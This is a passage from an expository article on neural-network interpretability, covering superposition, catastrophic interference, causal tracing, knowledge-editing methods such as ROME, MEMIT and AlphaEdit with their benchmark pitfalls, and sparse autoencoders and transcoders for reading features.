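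Packing many features into the same weights is mainly a problem for anyone trying to interpret single neurons. If features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, and many neurons become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025) looked for the worst cases by measuring how far each neuron's outputs departed from a bell curve. The neurons that departed furthest were also the ones that most often had to produce very different outputs for similar inputs. In the language model Llama-3-8B, performance collapsed when the researchers took the 3% of neurons in each MLP matrix that departed furthest and set 95% or more of their weights to zero. The model kept most of its abilities when they did the same to a random 3%.

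They then sorted the inputs into 16 groups and gave each group its own thinned-out copy of the affected neurons. This recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that these neurons were computing different things for different inputs and needed different weights for each. The measure is indirect, though, because it doesn't count concepts, and a neuron that computes one difficult function might also have an odd distribution.

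### Why new learning damages old learning

Gradient descent itself adds outer products to a matrix. If the error on one fact is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Wk - v \rVert^2$, the training rule becomes

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top$$

The update is the correction times the key. Backpropagation produces updates of the same form for every matrix in a deep network, with the layer's input as the key and an error signal from later layers as the correction. (Common optimisers then rescale them.) A trained matrix is therefore roughly its random starting values plus a very long sum of outer products. For any other key $k'$, a single update changes the output by

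$$\Delta(Wk') = \eta\,(v - Wk)\,(k \cdot k')$$

So the damage to an old fact is the size of the new correction times the overlap between the keys. Take the identity matrix, which stores facts 1 and 2, and teach it fact 3 in one full step ($\eta = 1$). The matrix becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now $k_3$ returns exactly (0, 1), as it should, but learning this fact has destroyed two others. The highest-scoring answer for $k_1$ is $v_3$, and $k_2$ returns (0, 0), which is no answer.

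Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Limited capacity does not fully explain it, because the matrix in the table above holds all three facts. Training on the three in rotation, with a loss that rewards the right ranking, would lead to a matrix like that one. Training on fact 3 alone causes the damage because the loss then doesn't include errors on the other two.

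Rare items are in a similar position even when the data are well mixed, because the network sees so much else between appearances. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted examples of invented tasks at controlled rates. One task was to compare pairs of tokens by a made-up ordering. In one experiment, they kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 in every hundredth batch. The models learned less when the gaps were long.

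Huang and colleagues also compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the weights of the most relevant neurons with the direction the task required. In a model with 20 million weights, the similarity between the two averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights the task used. In a model with a billion weights, the similarity was almost exactly zero. Their explanation fits the update rule. Once a large model has learned the common material, the correction $v - Wk$ for that material is small, so it does little damage to anything else. A small model never finishes learning the common material, so corrections for it keep erasing the little the model learns of the rare task. The researchers measured these directions for only one task and one layer, but the effect on learning also appeared in a simplified model they could analyse mathematically.

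### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that crowding cannot explain all overlap. It compares pairs of networks that had the same architecture and produced the same output, but had come about in different ways. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network generated each picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm mutated and combined the networks that visitors chose, and sometimes added neurons. Nobody set a target, and over many generations visitors arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

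Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performed the same computation. They then gave that architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the evolved network's picture. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals. Because the inputs are positions in a picture, every hidden neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how each network builds up its output.

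In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and the later layers build on it, while in the trained copy it appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved skull, one opened and closed the mouth and another produced a wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained apple, a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. The researchers described the trained networks as having a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, with several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other.

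They suspect that language models have the same problem. In their best-known example, GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted ten animals instead of nine when given three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such errors are suggestive, but the skull networks show that a network's behaviour is weak evidence of what is happening inside it.

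### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the trained networks may be orderly in a different set of coordinates. Directions in superposition don't line up with neurons, so we shouldn't expect single neurons or weights to make sense. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the skull network's activity along its principal components (the directions in which it varies most), but it looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied the weights along random directions, which favours no particular coordinates. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained one still lost its structure.

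This shows a real difference between the two networks, but the trained one could still have separable parts. In the two-by-two memory, subtracting a randomly chosen component would almost always damage both facts, even though subtracting the right component removes one of them perfectly. In a larger matrix, a random search is very unlikely to find the right direction.

The choice of pictures also favours evolution. People picked them from images that compact evolved networks had produced, so a neat solution was guaranteed to exist. The disorder may also come from optimising directly for a fixed target, whichever algorithm is used, rather than from gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced more bloated networks than the originals. The unusual mixture of nonlinearities in the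 evolved networks does not explain the result, because networks using only ReLU were just as disorderly.

Later work suggests that gradient descent can produce tidier networks with help. Do and colleagues repeatedly removed one of any two neurons whose activity was nearly the same, then retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry. Standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and results quickly got worse with more or fewer. But when Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, the tidy structure disappeared, which makes it seem less likely that more varied data will solve the problem. A weakness of their score is that it counts how many weights can change while the picture remains recognisable, so a weight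 that does almost nothing counts as a good one.

They offer a counting argument for why training usually misses the tidy solutions. For a picture made of $P$ parts and a network with $L$ layers of width $N$, they bound the share of all good solutions that are tidy by

$$\frac{N!}{(N-P)!\;N^{P(L-1)}}$$

With three parts and three layers, the bound is about 1 in 1,400 at width 10 and 1 in a million at width 100. (With two layers, the bound approaches 1 as the network widens, so it rules nothing out, although the paper states that it shrinks there too.) A small share makes it likely that training will reach a different solution, but as the paper acknowledges, some rare solutions are easy to reach.

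Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what gradient descent is asked to do. They trained a second, small network to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and penalised the main network when the reconstruction was poor:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. In successful runs on the butterfly, more of the hidden neurons had symmetrical patterns, although the results depended on the random starting weights and the butterfly's body came out slightly worse. The team also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Networks learning such problems typically memorise the training examples first and only much later start to get new ones right, a delay called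 grokking. The transformer needed a median of 98,000 steps to reach that later stage with a standard penalty on large weights, and 8,000 when the best version of the new penalty was added. This suggests that the regularity has practical value, though faster learning doesn't show that the network has separable parts.

### What better training could remove

The evolved weights fit into the same architecture as the trained skull network, so that network had room for a tidy solution that training did not find. Fracture and the entanglement that comes with it are therefore mostly a product of how people train networks, and the compression penalty suggests that they can reduce both without giving up gradient descent. No penalty could remove the overlap among 23,000 telephone numbers in a 384-by-384 matrix, because arbitrary facts have no common pattern to exploit, and a network that stores more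 of them than it has dimensions has to let them overlap. This overlap makes catastrophic interference possible, and the order of the data and the size of the model determine how bad it gets.

Large language models probably contain both kinds of entanglement, in unknown proportions. Sheppard and colleagues note that researchers have found that these models represent days of the week, colours and counting in orderly geometric arrangements, and they cite Nick Cammarata's view that networks are easier to understand than people had thought. They also cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning. They suggest that models represent well-covered topics cleanly and thinly covered ones in fragments. This is plausible and would fit what Huang and colleagues found about rare tasks, but evidence from prompts can't show whether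 it is true.

Superposition and fracture make knowledge hard to isolate in different ways. A fact in superposition may have a single direction, but that direction is hard to find and can't be removed without some damage to the knowledge that overlaps with it. A fractured skill has several separate mechanisms, so a researcher can remove one cleanly and find that the model still has the skill in other contexts.

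## Locating a single fact and changing it

A single fact is about the smallest piece of knowledge anyone would want to isolate, and researchers can test whether they have found one by changing it and seeing which answers change. Suppose an engineer wants a language model to place the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, in Paris. (Researchers often insert false facts because the model can't have learned them already.) The engineer chooses a prompt that the model answers with the old fact, traces which layers affect the answer, changes some weights in one of them, and tests the model on the prompt, on rewordings and on other facts. Researchers developed this method between 2021 and 2023. Newer methods keep much of its arithmetic but are designed mainly to protect the rest of the model, and at least one skips the tracing.

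### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. The clean run uses the normal prompt and saves every activation.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
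3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token position.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" that it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later carries the result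 to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

A large effect from restoring activations shows where information about the Space Needle passes through, which may not be where the weights store it, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example. Researchers also usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location even less precise.

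A year earlier, Dai and colleagues had proposed a much smaller unit, the knowledge neuron. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, describe how the method scores each MLP neuron. It raises the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value $a$ and adds up how strongly the probability $P$ of the correct answer responds on the way:

$$\text{score} = a \int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

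If all the other neurons stay fixed, the score equals $P(a) - P(0)$, the amount by which $P$ would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The score therefore measures whether each neuron is necessary on its own, and it can miss neurons that compensate for one another. The neurons with the highest scores are the fact's knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues checked them by zeroing or doubling their activations and measuring whether the model became less or more likely to produce the fact.

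### Writing a new fact into a matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), developed by Meng and colleagues, edits a whole matrix instead. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory, like the ones in the previous section, with the neurons' activations as keys and the layer's outputs as values. An edit has three steps.

1. *Find the key.* Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the MLP neurons' activations at the last token. This average, $k_*$, is the layer's key for the subject.
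2. *Find the value.* Search for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that it still describes a tower. No weights change yet.
3. *Insert the pair.* Change the matrix so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

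The added part is a rank-one component, like the Paris matrix. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C = KK^\top$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. Its inverse shifts the change toward directions those keys use less.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary keys use the first axis nine times as heavily as the second, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that the new key is (1, 1). Write $r$ for the correction $v_* - Wk_*$. A plain outer product would add $r$ times (0.5, 0.5), while ROME adds $r$ times (0.1, 0.9). Both give the new key the full correction. With ROME, the output for a common key, (1, 0), shifts by a tenth of $r$ instead of half, but the output for a rare key, (0, 1), shifts by nine tenths instead of half. ROME mostly moves interference to directions that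 Wikipedia text seldom uses, rather than avoiding it.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits. It contains 21,919 false statements, each with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins in rewordings | Similar subjects still right |
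|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing through knowledge neurons changed very little, fine-tuning changed too much, and ROME did well on all three measures. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the ROME-edited model described Curie as a physician in new sentences and still treated Robert Millikan as a physicist. Two other editing methods also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

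ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, explain its calculation. Let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the keys and values of the new facts, and those of $K_0$ and $V_0$ the keys and values of facts to preserve. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

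$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Nobody has a list of everything a model has learned, so in practice $K_0$ comes from about 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. ROME requires an exact fit to the new fact, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones.

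### Edits that work in the wrong layer

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers, then used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers in turn. If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large.

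Edits did not work better where tracing showed a stronger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits to those facts still worked.

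ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. That could make the comparison unfair, but the result was similar when edits were tested on rewordings and similar subjects, and when fine-tuning was used to make the edits. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. One variant, nearly the same set-up as causal tracing, trained the model to give the right answer when the subject's name was noisy. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

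They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what the others add. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it makes a successful edit weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. ROME replaces what one layer retrieves for the Space Needle and leaves the other layers alone, so if "Seattle" came from somewhere else in the network, it is still stored there.

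A successful edit therefore does not test whether a component is necessary for the model's knowledge of a fact. The component that ROME adds is necessary for the new fact, since subtracting it after a single edit restores the old model exactly. But the engineer put that component there and knows what it is, while Ramsey and colleagues' argument was about knowledge that a network acquires through training.

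### Five wordings of the same fact

Huang and colleagues tested stability by having GPT-4o reword each of 1,000 facts from CounterFact four times. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", for example, became "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". A method that finds where GPT-J stores this fact should point to the same place for all five versions.

The average overlap between two versions was 37.3% for knowledge neurons, with about 15 neurons per prompt, and 32.7% for the three layers with the largest causal tracing effects. It was 7.2% for a third method, which looks for a circuit of connected components.

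They then compared the knowledge neurons with random ones on zsRE, a set of factual questions. Doubling the knowledge neurons' activations raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered it in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons, so the random neurons looked more necessary. ROME worked about as well in other layers as in the one it normally edits, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. The circuits also did badly on sufficiency, ranking the right answer first only 12.3% of the time when run alone.

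Huang and colleagues conclude that individual knowledge cannot be localised, which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. Two random choices of three layers out of GPT-J's 28 would overlap by about 11%, and two random sets of 15 neurons would hardly overlap at all, so the methods do detect something about the fact. Choosing layer 5 for one wording and layer 6 for another also counts as a miss, even if the two layers function similarly. The comparison with random neurons is harder to dismiss. But if a fact corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, any method that selects a handful of them would give unstable results like these. The study shows that three methods fail, but a method that uses a better unit might still succeed.

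Huang and colleagues argue that whole capabilities are easier to find than single facts. They split a set of maths problems in half and used each half to select neurons in Llama-2-7B. The two selections overlapped by 96%, but the neurons were not very specific to maths. Erasing them lowered accuracy on two sentiment tasks by 16 and 37 points.

### Related facts and neighbouring facts

Selectivity is hard to define for facts because changing one fact should also change some other answers. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and say that visitors pay in euros. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as it was, so an engineer has to edit each separately.

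Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits test whether an edit spreads to related facts and to questions that take several steps of reasoning. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) made up to 90 edits at once and found that methods that only overwrite facts levelled off at a low accuracy on such questions. Its own method, CODE, which trains the model on its own outputs, did better. CODE is closer to ordinary training than to changing one isolated part of the model. Ordinary training has its own risks, and one method in the comparison cut Qwen-2.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 72% to 39%.

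An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by changing facts it should have left alone. How often testers see this depends on which facts they check. The zsRE questions are a weak check because they sample unrelated facts from a huge range of subjects. Meng and colleagues found that nearly every editor, good or bad, scored about 24% on them, the same as the unedited model. CounterFact is a much better check because it tests subjects similar to the edited one, whose keys are more likely to overlap with the edited subject's key.

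### Tests that give away the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked why editing methods with nearly perfect published scores seemed to do much worse in use. They used six methods to try to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, one edit at a time, then asked the same questions in the normal way. The edited model averaged 38.5% correct, compared with about 96% under the usual editing tests.

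Much of the gap came from two testing practices. The first is teacher forcing, described in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), in which the tester feeds in the correct answer and checks whether the model predicts each token from the correct ones before it. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that gets "Wilhelm" wrong still receives it as a hint for "Conrad". The second is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model that should have answered "April 1st" wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the cutoff would have hidden the mistake. In tests on Llama-3-8B, letting the model stop by itself lowered ROME's success rate from 95% to 48%, and that of a simple form of fine-tuning from 100% to 20%. Using the same prompt for the edit and the test, and giving credit for partly correct answers, also raised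 scores.

Single edits had few side effects in these experiments. But after 1,000 consecutive edits, every method except simple fine-tuning was close to useless, with an average of 9.3% of edited facts correct, compared with 40.5% for fine-tuning. A method called GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the original weights, left unrelated answers intact but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

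### Thousands of edits

Interference between overlapping keys builds up with every edit. *LOKI* (2026) distinguishes between forgetting what the model learned in training and forgetting earlier edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the damage to a matrix's dominant singular directions, the ones along which it acts most strongly. The model's general abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits distort them.

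The most influential remedy is projection. Fang and colleagues' method, AlphaEdit, collects the keys of the facts to preserve and looks for directions that none of them use, called the null space. A matrix $P$ then keeps only the part of an edit that lies along those directions, so that $PK_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The preserved facts should then stay exactly the same, however large the edit. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the share of similar subjects with the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This would not have happened if the guarantee had been exact and had covered those subjects.

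Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then made further edits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
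| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A coin toss would also score near 50%. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's recovery was real. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. After 2,000 edits, even the models that scored well wrote incoherent text, although a fault in the published code may be part of the cause.

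*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains why the guarantee fails. The preserved keys normally use every direction to some extent, so the true null space contains only zero, as we should expect when a matrix holds more facts than it has dimensions. In the small example above, the two axes had weights of 9 and 1, so neither was free. AlphaEdit treats very small values as zero, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. BetaEdit adds a penalty for this disturbance, protects the keys of earlier edits as well, and recalculates the projection about every 1,000 edits.

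Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. BetaEdit succeeded on 73.2% of them in Llama-3-8B and 78.5% in Qwen3-4B, where every other method in the comparison scored zero. But by the same top-choice measure, correct answers about similar subjects fell from 21.8% to 10.2% in Llama-3 and from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3. This loss did not show up in the models' MMLU scores, which stayed close to 60%. BetaEdit also depends on each edit having a different subject, because edits with the same subject share a key. Even an ordinary update that changes a company's chief executive and headquarters breaks that condition.

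The choice of facts to preserve also matters. *Moir* (2026) found that when editing protects only a standard sample of text, mathematical reasoning and code generation collapse because the sample doesn't cover them. ROME, which pushes changes into rarely used directions, would have the same weakness, since a direction that is rare in Wikipedia may be common in code. MOIR instead has the model generate its own sample, which takes about two hours per model and reduces this damage.

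*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest number of edits so far, up to 2 million, with high accuracy. For each edit, the method takes the activations at the answer's position and the gradient that would make the answer more likely, rescales both using running averages from earlier edits, and solves for a weight change in one step. It does not require identifying the fact's subject or tracing where the old fact is. Its success is useful for updating models, but it is not evidence that a model's original facts occupy separable parts of the weights.

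## Reading the features in a network's activations

The searches for single facts gave unstable results, possibly because researchers looked for whole neurons and layers when the fact was a direction spread over many neurons. If a network uses superposition, its features are overlapping directions, and nobody knows in advance what they are or how many there are. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from the activations of a larger one. It does not change the larger network, so it is mainly a tool for inspecting knowledge.

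### Learning a dictionary

An SAE takes an activation vector $h$, such as the contents of the residual stream at one token, and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results to rebuild $h$. Researchers call each entry, together with its direction, a feature, although it is only the autoencoder's estimate of a feature in the network. They call the whole set a dictionary.

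Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours codes with few active features. Without the second term, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. The directions are kept at length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions, without reducing the number of active features.

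Suppose a network packs three features into two neurons, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with no offsets. For the activation (2, 0), it computes the scores 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into the code (2, 0, 0), which decodes back to (2, 0). If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. Like superposition, the method works best when few features are active at once.

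The designer has to choose how many features the dictionary contains and how many can be active together. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. This sets the sparsity directly and avoids the penalty's tendency to make active features too weak. They also point out that low error is not enough, because an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could store every possible activation as its own entry without explaining any of them.

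Small dictionaries miss rare concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimate that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working features.

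### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the 34 million features responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in languages including Russian, Japanese and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. To see whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, holding it at a chosen value while the model ran. When they clamped it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

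The experiment shows that this direction can push the output towards the bridge, but the feature was set so far outside its normal range that the result is weak evidence of what it usually does. The evidence is better for a feature that responds to errors in code. It is active when someone misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling occurs in English prose. Clamping it to a high value made the model produce an error message for correct code, while a large negative value made the model give the result that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

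A feature's name can still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weak activations were less specific, covering other landmarks and tourist attractions, but they argue that strong activations matter most for the model's behaviour. Focusing on strong activations is reasonable for steering a model, but anyone using the feature as a detector has to decide how strong an activation must be to count.

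### Drawing circuits with transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how one leads to another. The MLP layers in between are hard to follow because each feature involves many neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced an MLP layer with a *transcoder*, which is wider but has few active units. It looks like an SAE, except that it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

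$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Connections between transcoder features are easy to calculate. Let $d_i$ be the output direction of an earlier feature and $e_j$ the input direction of a later one. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the earlier feature adds

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the later one's input. The number in brackets is the same for every prompt, and only the activation $z_i$ changes.

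In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders, whose features take input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with these transcoders, the new model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts, excluding those where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoders' remaining error back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, so the outputs match the original model's exactly. They can then draw an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are mostly active features and the lines show how much one node contributes to another.

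*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the graph had identified a real intermediate step, which never appears in the model's text.

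Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the method often fell short is that the graphs take attention patterns as given, without explaining them. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it had recognised that option as right. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Several groups have rebuilt the original method for open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

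A graph can also leave out steps that the transcoder bypasses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with an ordinary transcoder at each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph is wrong about how the original model works if that model has this loop.

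### Using features to find facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tested whether features are a better unit than neurons for locating facts. They used existing SAEs for the 2- and 9-billion-weight Gemma-2 models to compare features from three places in each layer with knowledge neurons. For each fact, they set the most active features or the selected neurons to zero and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, as a share of its original value. They also scored how well GPT-4o mini could predict each unit's activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

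| Unit | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features after the MLP | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features inside the MLP | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features after attention | 42% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing one feature after the MLP lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. The comparison somewhat favours features. Chen and colleagues removed a feature by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, so reconstruction errors could also have lowered the probability, whereas they set neurons to zero directly.

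Researchers tested how selective features and neurons were by varying the share of the model's inputs that concerned five kinds of fact, such as people's employers. Features associated with those facts showed little activity when none of the inputs concerned them and became more active as the share rose, whereas the neurons were active even when the share was zero. This is good evidence that features separate kinds of fact better than neurons do, but it doesn't show that an individual fact, such as the Space Needle's location, has its own feature.

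### What the dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which uses a model with the whole activation set to zero as its baseline. Zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

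A larger dictionary would help, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. But even a very large dictionary may not remove all the error. Gao and colleagues' formulas for predicting it fitted much better when they included some error that remains however large the dictionary is. The researchers suggest that some of the activation may be noise or have a structure that sparse features can't capture.

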